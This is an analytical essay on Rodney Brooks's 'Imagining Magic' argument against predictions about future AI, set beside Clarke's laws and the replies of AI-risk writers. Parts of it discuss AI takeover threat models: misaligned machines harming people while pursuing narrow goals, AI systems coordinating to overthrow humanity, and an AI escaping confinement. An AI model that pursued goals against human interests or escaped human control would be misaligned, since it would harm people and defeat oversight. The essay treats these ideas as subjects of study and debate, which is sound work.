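# Newton and the iPhone: Rodney Brooks's warning against imagining future AI as magic

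## What Brooks wrote, and what he was arguing against

In 2017, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a thought experiment about how people reason about artificial intelligence (AI) that does not exist yet. A time machine brings Isaac Newton to the present, and someone hands him an iPhone. Despite his brilliance, Newton cannot work out what it is or what its limits are. Brooks thinks everyone is in Newton's position when they imagine the AI of the far future. Nobody knows what such a machine would be unable to do, so people talk as if it could do anything, and no evidence can count against their claims.

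Brooks has spent his working life building robots. He joined the faculty of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1984 and ran its main AI laboratory from 1997 to 2007, according to MIT CSAIL's *Rodney Brooks* page. He also co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, then Rethink Robotics, and in 2019 Robust AI. *Helping robots fit into the human workplace* (Winn, 2026) describes Robust AI's wheeled carts, which move goods around warehouses alongside human pickers.

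### The essay and its two versions

Brooks published *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* on his blog on September 7, 2017, prompted by two news items from the days just before. One was a New York Times opinion piece by Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Brooks liked because it argued against treating AI as a threat to human existence. The other was a MarketWatch story that robots would take half of today's jobs within 10 to 20 years, which he called ludicrous. The story seemed to predict that the number of American grounds and maintenance workers would fall from a million to 50,000. Brooks (2017) pointed out that no robots were then doing those jobs, and that there had been no realistic demonstrations of robots doing them. He wanted to know why people kept making such predictions, and why he and Etzioni had to keep spending time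 pushing back.

Brooks published a shorter version of the blog post in *MIT Technology Review* on October 6. The biggest cut is near the start, where the blog post sorts the predictions he objects to into four kinds and discusses each in turn. *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, the magazine version, covers them in one sentence, about fears of mass job loss, of the Singularity, and of AI "that has values different from ours and might try to destroy us". (Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017) quoted that sentence three days later.) The last item in the sentence combines two fears that the blog post treats separately, so the blog post is the better guide to what he was arguing against.

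### The four predictions

The first is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which usually means AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people do. Brooks uses the term for autonomous agents that operate in the physical world much as living beings do, with an ongoing existence of their own. He went into the field to build such agents, and he writes that "of course this is possible in principle". But in 2017 he thought they were still far off. AGI research seemed to him stuck on the same problems of reasoning and common sense that had held AI back for at least fifty years, and he allowed that humans might not be smart enough to solve them.

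The next idea is the Singularity, which Bundy (2016) defines as the point at which artificial intelligence exceeds human intelligence. Bundy traces the word to the mathematician John von Neumann through a 1958 recollection by Stanislaw Ulam. As Brooks describes it, an AI with goals of its own at some point becomes better at AI research than people are. Computers keep getting faster, the AI improves itself without further human help, and nobody can say what the world looks like afterwards. Brooks objected that computing power alone does not produce programs able to rewrite themselves. As of September 2017, he wrote, no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming class. On copying a brain instead, he wrote that researchers had known the full wiring of a worm with 302 neurons for about thirty years, but the project trying to simulate that worm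 was not yet halfway there.

He is also rude about the Singularity's followers, whom he describes in religious terms. He says believers are happy to give post-Singularity AI incredible power because nobody can predict what it will do. Some of them expect to upload their minds and live forever, and the disciples of one unnamed "prophet" give the year as 2029. Brooks (2026) still compares such thinking to religion. *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does* lists three beliefs that hype about a new technology produces, including that the world has just changed forever, and remarks that they resemble the thoughts on which new religions or cults are founded.

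His third target is the prediction of misaligned values, in which machines become superhuman at getting things done in a complicated world but do not share human values, and cause harm as a result. The extreme version of this worry involves superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Brooks quotes a proponent anonymously, "as an act of generosity". The quotation comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2015 answer on the website Edge. Russell argues there that an AI system maximizes whatever goal its designers give it, and that getting better at maximizing does not improve the goal. A machine whose only goal is to make paper clips might invent incredible technologies while turning all the matter it can reach into paper clips, but "its decisions are still just plain dumb". Russell wanted research on machines that learn what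 people value by watching how they behave, with the eventual aim of intelligence "provably aligned" with human values.

Brooks reuses the phrase, saying it is just plain dumb to think that technology might evolve this way. He says a program clever enough to subvert human society while pursuing a goal humans had set would have to understand the trouble it was causing them. He grants that milder versions happen, as when someone buys an airline ticket and then sees advertisements for the same trip for days. That system has a badly designed objective, but it is hardly super-capable. He considers proofs of alignment a vain hope, since large teams working for years cannot prove a 1,000-line program safe from hackers. He adds that people lived for thousands of years with horses, which are strong and autonomous and have their own desires, without ever having a theorem about them.

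A reader challenged him on this in the comments, arguing that facts about how to reach a goal need not overlap with facts about keeping humans happy, and asking why a machine couldn't have the first without the second. Brooks answered that the machine would have to trick people into handing over things they would rather keep in order to take everything from human society, and that it would need to know what people want to do so. The reader conceded the point but replied, in the last comment of the exchange, that knowing what people want gives a machine no reason to care.

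The last idea Brooks argues against is that machines will come to dislike humans and set out to destroy them. He regards this as a Hollywood fantasy running from *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) to *I, Robot* (2004), and as "even wronger" than the worry about values. The two differ in motive, since Russell's paper-clip machine is not hostile to humans. Brooks treats military robots as a separate issue, which he thinks the press and "fear mongering" people confuse with this one.

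### Seven errors, one of them magic

Brooks attributes these predictions to seven errors. People overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. They imagine future technology as magic. They take a machine's performance at one task as evidence of the broad competence a person would need to do it. They use words such as "learn" that have many meanings, and they assume that exponential growth will continue. They picture a future in which one invention arrives and nothing else has changed, as in the movies. Finally, they expect new systems to spread through the physical world as fast as software updates.

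In the blog post, Brooks marks each heading with letters to show which predictions the error damages most. He marks "Imagining Magic" with three of the four: the Singularity, misaligned values and hostile machines. He leaves out AGI, which is a little odd, because the dispute he describes from his own experience of the error is about whether to fear "just plain AGI".

### Newton in the chapel

The section on magic starts with science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's saying that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. To illustrate this, Brooks imagines a time machine bringing Newton forward from the late 17th century to Trinity College Chapel in Cambridge. The chapel was already a hundred years old in Newton's day, so he may not realize that the date has changed.

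Newton then sees the phone, its screen lit up and full of icons. He had used a prism to split sunlight into colors and recombine them, and he would surely be surprised to see such vivid colors coming from so small an object in a dark chapel. Next he watches a film of the English countryside, perhaps with animals he knows, that shows nothing from the future. He then hears familiar church music. Finally he sees a web page with the 500-odd pages of his own annotated copy of the *Principia*, his work on motion and gravity, and learns to pinch the screen to zoom in. Although the device is new to him, he could recognize everything he sees and hears on it.

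Brooks thinks Newton would fail to give "even the barest coherent outline" of what an iPhone is. Newton invented calculus and explained optics and gravity, but he never managed to separate chemistry from alchemy. Brooks expects he would take the phone for something occult, a subject that interested him a good deal.

The second half of the demonstration supports the argument about limits. Newton sees the phone light up the dark, take photographs, film, and record sound. It serves as a magnifying glass and a mirror, does arithmetic very quickly and to many decimal places, and counts his steps as he carries it. After seeing all this, what else would he suppose it could do?

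Brooks asks whether Newton would guess that the phone could let him talk immediately to people anywhere in the world. He also asks whether Newton would expect it to work forever, as a prism does. Newton lived a century before the birth of Michael Faraday, the pioneer of electricity, so he would have no notion of a battery that needs recharging. Finally, Brooks asks whether Newton might think that a phone that gives light without fire could also turn lead into gold.

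The phone can do the first of these things but not the other two. So in the blog version, Newton might miss a power the phone has and also credit it with powers it lacks. In the magazine version, somebody shows him that the phone can carry his voice around the world, and the only guesses left for him to make are overestimates.

### The argument

From the story Brooks moves straight to AI. Written out as steps, in his order, the argument runs like this:

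1. Some imagined future technology is very far from the technology that people have and understand today.
2. When it is far enough away, people do not know its limitations. For them, as for Newton, it becomes indistinguishable from magic.
3. Once a technology has passed "that magic line", nothing that anyone says about it is falsifiable, meaning that no observation could count against it.
4. AGI is a case of this. Nobody has any real idea how to build one, or knows whether it can exist at all, so its properties are "completely unknown".
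5. In debate, therefore, AGI quickly becomes magical and super powerful, without limit.
6. But nothing in the universe is without limit, and that includes "magical future AI".
7. So people should watch out for arguments that rest on magical future technology. Nobody can ever refute them. Each is "a faith-based argument, not a scientific argument".

Between the third and fourth steps, Brooks says he keeps running into this problem when he debates whether people should fear AGI. His opponents tell him that he does not understand how powerful it will be. "That is not an argument", he writes. His reason, given in the fourth step, is that they are describing the powers of something no one knows how to make.

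In that step, Brooks doubts whether AGI can exist at all, which goes further than his earlier remark in the essay that of course it is possible in principle. He may mean, though he doesn't spell it out, that AGI is possible in principle but beyond human engineers, which is roughly what he says when he first discusses it.

The magazine text keeps the argument's structure but changes some of the wording. It drops the phrase "magic line" and makes the third step conditional, so that claims about the technology are no longer falsifiable *if* it becomes indistinguishable from magic. It also drops the list of four predictions, so Brooks defines AGI in the passage itself, and he adds that he would like it to exist.

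Brooks put the argument more plainly in the comments under the blog post. A reader had worried that the same reasoning would let people dismiss global warming. Brooks replied that there had long been data for warming, but there was "no evidence at all" that superintelligent machines were possible, let alone close. He added that people can imagine all sorts of horrible futures without evidence, and at some point they have to tell science fiction from reality or fear will freeze them.

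### The talk behind the essay

Another commenter asked what Brooks thought of a TED talk by Sam Harris, the neuroscientist and author. Brooks replied that he had argued with Harris before the talk about how wrong he was, and that Harris told him he had moderated his position somewhat as a result. Brooks took notes in the audience and counted six fundamental errors. Two of them, magic and Hollywood plots, are among the essay's seven deadly sins and "partially inspired the post". He thought he probably ought to write a detailed review, but he would have had to watch the talk a few more times to do it.

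In *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, a talk at the TEDSummit conference in June 2016, Harris (2016) argued from the assumptions that intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems, that people will keep improving their intelligent machines, and that humans are nowhere near the peak of possible intelligence. He told the audience that anyone who doubts that superintelligent AI is coming must find something wrong with one of these assumptions. On this view, the speed of progress does not matter, because any progress eventually leads to superintelligent AI.

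Brooks does not say which lines he had in mind when he wrote down "magic", but some of Harris's are obvious candidates. Harris said that machines smarter than people would very likely exceed them "in ways that we can't imagine". He imagined an AI no smarter than an average team of university researchers but running a million times faster, because electronic circuits are about a million times faster than biochemical ones. He calculated that it would do 20,000 years of human-level intellectual work in a week. He said that being six months ahead of the competition would therefore mean being at least 500,000 years ahead. He closed by saying that "we are in the process of building some sort of god".

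The charge of Hollywood plotting is harder to tie to a particular passage. Harris told the audience that armies of malicious robots were a caricature and not the likeliest danger. He compared future machines to people who put up a building on top of an anthill but have nothing against ants. Like Russell, he worries about misaligned values. But besides the villains, Brooks objected that the world in Hollywood stories stays as it is until the one great invention appears. He thought that by then people would have lived for years with lesser machines, first grumpy ones and then belligerent ones, and would have changed both the machines and the world along the way.

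## Clarke's third law and what Brooks does with it

Brooks takes the word "magic" from the third of Arthur C. Clarke's three half-joking laws about predicting technology. Clarke meant the laws mostly as a warning to experts who call things impossible, but Brooks uses the third to warn people who think a future machine could do anything.

### The three laws

With the first two slightly reworded, the laws are:

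1. If a distinguished but elderly scientist says something is possible, he is almost certainly right. If he says it is impossible, he is very probably wrong.
2. To find out where the possible ends, one has to try the impossible things that lie just beyond it.
3. "Any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic."

Clarke's first two laws come from his 1962 book *Profiles of the Future*, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Clarke's Laws*. He called the first simply Clarke's Law. The second was a remark in the same chapter, "Hazards of Prophecy: The Failure of Imagination", and got its number from the French translation. The third isn't in the 1962 book, though people often cite it from there. The biologist Jerry Coyne went to a library to check, and readers of Why Evolution Is True's *Crowdsourcing Clarke's Third Law* (2014) helped him trace it to a letter that *Science* printed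 on January 19, 1968. Mullins (2009), in *Clarke's Laws (UNCLASSIFIED)*, found all three laws in *Time* magazine that July. Clarke added the third to his book in a 1973 footnote, remarking that three laws had been enough for Newton. Brooks repeats the joke just before he introduces Newton.

Clarke's letter to *Science* was about UFOs. He wrote that interstellar travel should come within two or three centuries of controlled nuclear fusion, and that the real mystery was why no genuine UFOs had turned up. If any did, humans would presumably mistake their builders' engineering for magic.

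The third law is about what an observer understands. The idea is much older than Clarke. The University of Warwick's *Clarke's Third Law* includes a 13th-century version by Roger Bacon, who wrote that the "unlearned" take many secrets of art and nature for magic. In Mark Twain's *A Connecticut Yankee in King Arthur's Court* (1889), a 19th-century engineer passes for a wizard, and the joke works because readers know how he does it. An iPhone would likewise seem like magic to Newton but not to the engineers who built it, although its battery would run down equally fast for all of them.

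### Clarke's own time travelers

Clarke's chapter contains a thought experiment much like Brooks's, which Brooks doesn't mention. Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017) reprints most of the text. Clarke imagines showing modern machines to Archimedes, Leonardo da Vinci, Galileo and Benjamin Franklin. He thinks the materials and workmanship would astonish all four, but that they would then understand a diesel engine, a car, a steam turbine or a helicopter, as long as they didn't look too closely at the electrical parts. Leonardo would recognize several from his own notebooks.

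None of them could have made sense of a television, a computer, a nuclear reactor or a radar installation. Clarke says this is because these machines depend on things like electron beams and atomic fission, which nobody born before the 20th century had the concepts to understand. He insists that complexity is not the reason. In the 1999 edition, extracted at length in Arsov's *Quotes* (2025), Clarke replaced the television with a video recorder and added that a DVD, a featureless silver disc, would be among the hardest things to explain. Newton comes between Galileo and Franklin, and an iPhone is a computer with radios in it, so Clarke would presumably have agreed with Brooks that Newton couldn't explain one.

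But he drew a different lesson. He recommended the exercise to would-be prophets as a way to keep an open mind, and he surrounded it with stories about experts who had ruled things out too soon. The astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that no known materials and forces could make a practical flying machine, around the time the Wright brothers were mounting a gasoline engine on wings. The philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that nobody would ever know the chemistry of the stars, which the spectroscope later revealed. Ernest Rutherford, who did more than anyone to reveal the structure of the atom, made fun of people who hoped to harness its energy, but the first chain reaction took place five years after his death.

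Clarke acknowledged that people can make the opposite mistake of having too much imagination, but he thought this was "much rarer than too little" and mostly brought them frustration and failure. He may not have been the best judge of this. In an article for Caltech from around 1970, he wrote that ultra-intelligent machines would probably arrive by 2001, and that when they did, "all bets are off". Brooks could have used this as an example, because Clarke got the date wrong and stopped forecasting at the point where he would have had to say what the machines could do.

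### Three meanings of "magic"

People who call a device magic can mean at least three things: that they can't explain it, that it breaks the laws of physics, or that it can do anything, like a genie. Clarke's law is only about the first.

Clarke's best example distinguishes between being unexplained, breaking a physical law, and having no limits. Suppose someone tells a scientist in 1890 that two pieces of uranium-235 do nothing while they are apart, but release as much energy as ten thousand tons of coal if they are brought together suddenly. "That's magic, not science", the skeptical scientist replies. He can't explain the claim, and he mistakenly thinks it violates the conservation of energy because he doesn't know about the energy's source. The bomb also has limits. It releases a definite amount of energy under definite conditions, and he could test the claim if he had the uranium.

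In the second step of Brooks's argument, people don't understand a far-off technology, so they don't know its limitations. That is close enough to what Clarke meant. The third step, that no claim about such a technology is falsifiable, needs much more support. The scientist of 1890 was baffled, but he could still have checked. A claim escapes every test only if the technology can do anything, or if the person making the claim won't say what it can do. Brooks goes from calling the technology "indistinguishable from magic" to saying, in the next sentence, that nobody can falsify claims about it "because it is magic".

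By the fifth step, "magic" means unlimited power, and Brooks blames his opponents for this change in meaning. He writes that AGI becomes super powerful "rhetorically", in debates with people who want him to fear it. That is a fair complaint about how anyone who argues this way talks, but it doesn't follow from Clarke's law, since people can be baffled by a machine without concluding that its power is unlimited. In *Doctor Who*, one of the University of Warwick's examples, most people who come across the Time Lords' technology accept that it is technology.

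People can also imagine wild powers for familiar things. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, discusses Clarke's "perplex the ancient" test in The Technium's *Expected and Unexpected Inventions*. He thinks people easily expect inventions they can picture by analogy with something they know, while inventions based on invisible forces baffle them. He writes that almost nothing a pill could do would surprise anyone, even if it made people invisible.

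Brooks relies on the laws of physics only at the sixth step, where he rejects unlimited power by saying that nothing in the universe is without limit. Someone who thinks AGI would have enormous but finite power can agree with him about that.

### Two days with the phone

Newton has one advantage over everyone who argued about AGI in 2017, because he is holding the technology he is trying to understand. Brooks ends the story with Newton's first guesses, but suppose the time machine left Newton in Cambridge for a couple of days.

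Newton would soon learn that the phone doesn't work forever. If he kept the film playing, the screen would go dark within a day or so, and he wouldn't need to know about electricity to notice. He might even expect it, because the phone, unlike a prism, gives off its own light, as a candle does, and candles burn down. He could see that its light is too weak to reach the far end of the chapel. He could divide one by seven on the phone and see where the digits stop, or count his own steps and perhaps find that the phone's count was wrong.

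Newton could also leave the phone on a lump of lead overnight. If the lead was unchanged in the morning, he could rule out the simplest version of his theory, that contact alone transmutes lead. He couldn't rule out every version, because an alchemist can always suppose that he hasn't found the right procedure yet. Brooks objects to this way of protecting a theory from disproof, but it results from how Newton chooses to state his theory, not from the phone being mysterious.

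Newton wouldn't need to know what a phone is to learn any of this. He had already calculated the effects of gravity on the moon and the tides while admitting that he didn't know what caused gravity. Clarke, too, thought people could learn a lot from technology they didn't understand. In *When Earthman and Alien Meet*, published the same month as his letter to *Science*, Clarke (1968) imagined Americans of Lincoln's time watching modern television programs. Much of what they saw would make no sense to them, but they would learn that heavier-than-air machines could fly, and could work out the principles of their design just by looking. He was less hopeful about Neanderthals confronted with New York City, who might be so shocked that they gave up.

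Newton couldn't discover everything about the phone by testing it. He might press the right icon by accident and hear a voice, but he couldn't work out that it came by radio, or that the call depended on masts, cables and another phone. He could read his annotated *Principia* on a web page without knowing that the phone was fetching it from somewhere else. If the page stopped loading in a cellar, he would have found a real limit but couldn't explain it. He would also have no reason to suspect that a new program could give the phone abilities it had lacked in his tests.

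Experiments are much better at ruling out wrong guesses than at suggesting powers no one has thought of, so after two days Newton might well be underestimating the phone. Brooks could reply that his objection to claims about AGI is that there was no machine to test in 2017, so nothing corrected the exaggerations.

### Errors in both directions

In Brooks's story, Newton could fail to guess that the phone makes calls and could also imagine that it makes gold. Clarke's chapter helps explain why these guesses are hard to tell apart. In a list that Arsov copied out, Clarke separates the inventions nobody saw coming from ideas that people had entertained for hundreds or thousands of years. Radio, photography and sound recording are among the surprises, while telephones and transmutation are among the old ideas, along with immortality and levitation. Newton might therefore think of both speaking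 across great distances and making gold, largely because people had long imagined both. Without trying them, he couldn't know which one the phone could do. Clarke says that some of the old ideas have come true, others will, and others may be impossible, and he asks which.

This is awkward for Brooks, because he only warns against guessing too high. If people don't know what a technology will be unable to do, their guesses may also be too low, so their ignorance is a reason to be less confident rather than to expect less.

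Brooks also recognizes that people underestimate technologies in the long run. This is half of the first item on his list, and he says it is most likely true of AI. His main example is GPS, which the US military built to place bombs precisely and which now helps to synchronize the electrical grid and to determine which seeds go into which part of a field. He writes that the tiny size and price of the receiver in his watch would have been "incomprehensible" to the early GPS engineers. Unlike Newton with an iPhone, they understood the technology very well, but they still couldn't foresee how it would develop.

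He also says that the other six errors, magic included, help explain why people expect long-term developments too soon. The Newton story doesn't illustrate this well, because it is about what a device can do and has no bearing on when anyone will build one. The story better supports the point that anyone who says AGI will have a particular power should explain why, though the same applies to anyone who says AGI will lack one.

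### The first law and elderly scientists

Brooks sometimes says what future AI can't be. He writes that Russell's paper-clip program could not exist "in any version of the real world", though later in the essay he calls the properties of AGI completely unknown. He argues that the program is impossible based on how much it would have to understand. Still, he was an eminent scientist of 62 calling something impossible, which is the situation Clarke's first law describes.

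After quoting Clarke's laws, Brooks says he should probably be wary of the second sentence of the first law, which says that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong. His reason is that he is much more conservative than some others about how quickly AI will advance. He is old enough for the law to apply. Clarke joked that "elderly" means over thirty in physics, mathematics and astronautics, and that scientists over fifty are good for nothing but board meetings. But the law doesn't cover how quickly things happen. Clarke wrote in the book's introduction, "My only concern is with what, not with when". By the first law, Brooks is almost certainly right when he says AGI is possible in principle, and he should instead be wary of his flat denials.

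Scott Alexander opens his 2020 Slate Star Codex review of Russell's *Human Compatible* with Clarke's first law, which he uses to support Russell. He notes that Russell is only 58 but makes up for it in distinction. Since Russell says superintelligent AI is possible, "Clarke would recommend we listen". Alexander says he is only half joking, because he thinks it matters that a top AI scientist has written a book about the danger. If the law holds, Russell is also more likely than Brooks to be right about whether anyone will ever prove that an AI's goals match human values.

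The law isn't much of a guide to who is right. Clarke illustrated it with famous mistakes, and people don't collect the cases where scientists were right to call something impossible, such as perpetual motion. In 1977 Isaac Asimov proposed a corollary, quoted in SF Encyclopedia, that when the lay public fervently supports an idea that distinguished but elderly scientists denounce, the scientists are probably right. Brooks, who compares believers in the Singularity to followers of a religion, might prefer that version. It doesn't help him against Russell, who is not a layman and wrote the leading textbook on AI.

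## Unknown limits, no limits, and the replies of AI-risk writers

In his section on magic, Brooks says people tell him he doesn't understand how powerful AGI will be, and he answers that this is not an argument. He also says that everything in the universe has limits, including future AI. Both claims are right, but they establish less than he seems to want.

"You don't understand how powerful it will be" isn't an argument because it gives the listener nothing to examine. The speaker may have good reasons for expecting AGI to be powerful, but Brooks can stay unconvinced until they give them. He can't conclude that AGI would be weak, however, since he says its properties are completely unknown.

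The claim that everything has limits shows only that an AI's power would be finite. An AI would not need infinite power to do catastrophic harm, just as a truck does not need to travel near the speed of light to kill a pedestrian.

The important questions, then, are roughly where the limits lie and how anyone could find out. AI-risk writers have replied to Brooks on these questions, though mostly in response to other things he wrote. None appears to have answered the Newton story itself. Russell quoted the 2017 essay in 2019, but he was replying to Brooks's remarks about paper clips.

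### "No one knows, they just guess"

Three years before the essay, in a post that Robohub reprinted as *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), Brooks told people worried about malevolent AI to relax. He thought it was a mistake to worry about this "anytime in the next few hundred years". His example was the Roomba, which he said perhaps had more volition than any other robot in the world. It didn't know humans existed, and it treated a person in its path like any other obstacle.

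Brooks also cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions, made since 1950, about when human-level AI would arrive. Experts' predictions looked no different from other people's, and predictors strongly tended to put the date 15 to 25 years ahead. "To me that says that no one knows, they just guess", Brooks wrote. He then guessed that, with spectacular luck, there would be AI with the intentionality of a lizard within thirty years.

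Sotala found this odd. In a blog comment, he said the reasonable conclusion from his paper was that human-level AI might come soon or might take a long time, so nobody should be too confident in either direction. Rob Bensinger quoted the comment in January 2015 in MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, a reply to the 2014 post. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI and had published the study.)

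Bensinger compared AGI to flight. In 1850, a scientifically literate person who knew how many flying machines had failed could reasonably have doubted that anyone would build a working one within 60 years. But it probably would have been unreasonable to be confident that flight was centuries away, because that would have required a very good model of how flight works. Bensinger allowed that people thinking about AGI might be more like someone in 1750, with much longer to wait.

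Bensinger also thought Brooks was wrong to assume that people who worry about AGI must expect it soon. The public argument had started with the 2014 book *Superintelligence* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who was less confident of an early arrival than most experts. In a 2013 survey of the most cited AI researchers, the median answers were a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2070, and Bostrom thought the researchers should have put more weight on later dates. Bostrom and Bensinger wanted people to start early because making AGI safe might take longer than making it at all. Bensinger wrote that it wouldn't be much consolation to learn that AGI was 200 years away if safe AGI was 250 years away.

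Some people in the same circles sided with Brooks. In the LessWrong forum discussion *Rodney Brooks talks about Evil AI and mentions MIRI*, one commenter called him "a little glib" but agreed with most of what he said and thought safety research was probably mostly premature.

Russell's first reply to Brooks also dates from 2014, when both responded on Edge to *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014). In it, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that a religious mythology had grown up around a useful set of techniques. Russell used the example of Rutherford, as Clarke had, but gave more exact dates. On September 11, 1933, Rutherford dismissed hopes of getting power from the transmutation of atoms as "moonshine". The next day, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a neutron-induced chain reaction while crossing a road in London. Russell concluded that the gap between an expert's denial and the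 breakthrough may be "measured not in centuries, as Rod Brooks suggests, but in hours".

The idea came within hours of the denial, but Szilard didn't demonstrate neutron-induced fission of uranium until March 1939, more than five years later. The story also doesn't show how often experts are wrong in this way. Another LessWrong post, *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism*, mentions that scientists were right to be skeptical of the self-described psychic Uri Geller. Russell, though, said his example proved nothing about AI, and that people only needed a convincing argument for "a more-than-infinitesimal possibility" of disaster.

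Not all of these replies apply to the 2017 essay, where Brooks is more careful. In the section on magic he gives no date and says only that nobody knows how to build AGI or whether it can exist. But elsewhere he says that understanding how to build it is "far, far further away" than many pundits think, and Sotala's objection applies to that claim.

### Global warming and evidence

The reader who brought up global warming under the 2017 essay made a similar point about ignorance. The reader wrote that the global climate had never changed rapidly in human history, and that people had used similar arguments to deny that cars would soon replace horse-drawn carriages, which happened in less than two decades. The reader agreed that nobody could soundly predict when machines that didn't exist yet would come into use, but said this didn't mean they wouldn't. The comment was mostly about jobs, and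 the reader ended it by telling Brooks that he bore "a huge responsibility", because people in power like to hear that things will stay largely as they are.

Brooks answers that warming has data behind it, while superintelligence has no evidence at all. The distinction is real, because scientists can measure the planet's temperature and nobody in 2017 could measure anything about a superintelligent machine. But if only measurements of the thing itself count as evidence, nobody can have evidence about an invention before someone builds it. In 1933 Szilard had no chain reaction to measure, only reasons from physics to think one might work.

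Brooks accepts indirect evidence of this kind elsewhere in the comments. One reader's father had told him there weren't enough electrons in the universe to build a thinking machine. Brooks replied that he liked to think he was a thinking machine himself, so there seemed to be enough. He told someone else that people are machines made of biomolecules, and that it might in principle be possible to build machines "as intelligent as us".

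The human brain is excellent evidence that human-level intelligence is physically possible. It is weaker evidence that greater intelligence is possible, since it doesn't show how much higher intelligence can go. But it would be surprising if evolution had stopped at the maximum. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), asks what evidence there could be that no possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain.

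AI-risk writers have also used the climate comparison, but to make a point about how long preparation takes. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014), which answers other contributors to the Edge discussion and not Brooks, puts the greatest risks from both climate change and AI several decades away. It points out that thousands of people were already working on the climate, while only a handful were working on the safety of advanced AI. This argument doesn't require anyone to know what a superintelligence could do, but it does require some reason to think the danger is real, and Brooks says there isn't one.

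### How high the limits are

Russell also addresses, very briefly, the claim that nothing is without limit. His 2019 article lists some arguments by well-known AI researchers that he thinks "hardly merit refutation". One is that no physical quantity in the universe can be infinite, including intelligence, so worries about superintelligence are overblown. Russell doesn't say whose argument this is. It sounds a lot like Brooks, but Russell says he has read or heard dozens of such arguments in articles and at conferences, and Brooks doesn't explicitly conclude that the worries are overblown.

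Russell doesn't explain what is wrong with it, presumably because he thinks it's obvious. Intelligence can have a limit far above the human level. His reply to Kevin Kelly, later in the same article, helps show why this would matter. Kelly had argued that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell answers that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so by Kelly's reasoning people aren't smarter than chimpanzees. This is "cold comfort" to the chimpanzees, who survive only because humans allow it, and the fact that human intelligence is finite hasn't helped them either.

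Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss how high the limits might be in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that the laws of physics allow minds that think at least tens of thousands of times faster than people, never need to sleep, and can copy themselves and trade experiences. They add that an AI might get a decisive advantage from being much better than humans in only one or two respects.

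They also expect the charge that they are imagining magic. *Resources for Chapter 6*, part of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists the question "Aren't you imagining impossible sci-fi technology?" and the objection that even a superintelligence can't break the laws of physics among the topics the book covers. The supplement accepts the laws of physics and considers what they permit. The main example in its *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* is the ribosome, the part of a living cell that assembles proteins. Ribosomes can also build things that aren't made of protein, such as bone, by making enzymes that do the rest of the work. Every living thing is full of these tiny general-purpose factories, so such factories are possible.

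This answers anyone who says that such machines would break a physical law. Brooks could still object that it leaves out most of the engineering. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, calls the particular technologies in the story speculative, but says it is "an easier call" that a superintelligence's technology would run close to the physical limits. A list of what physics allows can't establish how close a superintelligence would get. Physics allows cells, for example, but evolution needed an enormous amount of time and a whole planet to produce the ones we have now.

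Some arguments about AI risk don't depend on powers like these. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* notes that other writers have focused on AI becoming vastly more intelligent than people. It instead considers AI systems with "human-like research and planning abilities" coordinating to overthrow humanity. Everyone knows roughly what human researchers and planners can do, so Brooks would need an objection other than magic. An obvious one is that the systems might not want to overthrow humanity. The essay assumes they would and sets that question aside for later.

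In a shorter essay from 2025, *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low*, the pseudonymous writer Expertium questions how well people recognize the impossible. Expertium was answering a commenter on Scott Alexander's blog who thought that superintelligent AI couldn't do anything too weird. Expertium agrees that intelligence can't override physics, but says that even some human feats seem like magic to most people, such as the drug lord Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán running his empire from prison. Expertium suggests telling this to anyone who thinks people could keep a superintelligent AI safely locked up.

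Readers found the example weak. One quoted an account in which Guzmán's brother ran the business while associates brought Guzmán suitcases of cash to bribe the prison staff. Expertium conceded that a locked-up AI wouldn't have money, but didn't think this would make a big difference. Money does seem to have made a big difference for Guzmán. The essay is right that an ability can astonish people and still be real, but this case also shows how much a clever person's power can depend on things other than intelligence.

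### Knowing and caring

Russell names Brooks when he responds to his claim about a different kind of limit. Brooks argues that a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand the trouble it was causing. If Brooks is right, machines become less likely to do the sort of damage Russell fears as they become more capable.

Russell calls this the most explicit criticism of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent a system is puts almost no restriction, in principle, on what it ultimately wants. Russell gives the example of a self-driving car, which won't start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 because it has become a better driver.

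He then argues that the behavior Brooks calls impossible is inevitable in the case Brooks describes. Brooks supposes that the machine's best plan for reaching its goals causes problems for people. Those problems must therefore involve things that people value but left out of the goals. The machine may be well aware of the effects on those things, but its goals give it no reason to treat those effects as a problem.

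Bensinger quotes an earlier and more mathematical version from Russell's 2014 reply. If a system is optimizing a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is less than *n*, it will often set the others to extreme values. For example, if a delivery company used a planning program designed only to minimize delivery times, the program might send trucks past a hospital all night. Even if the program had perfect data on the noise at every window, the noise would not change the route unless it affected delivery times.

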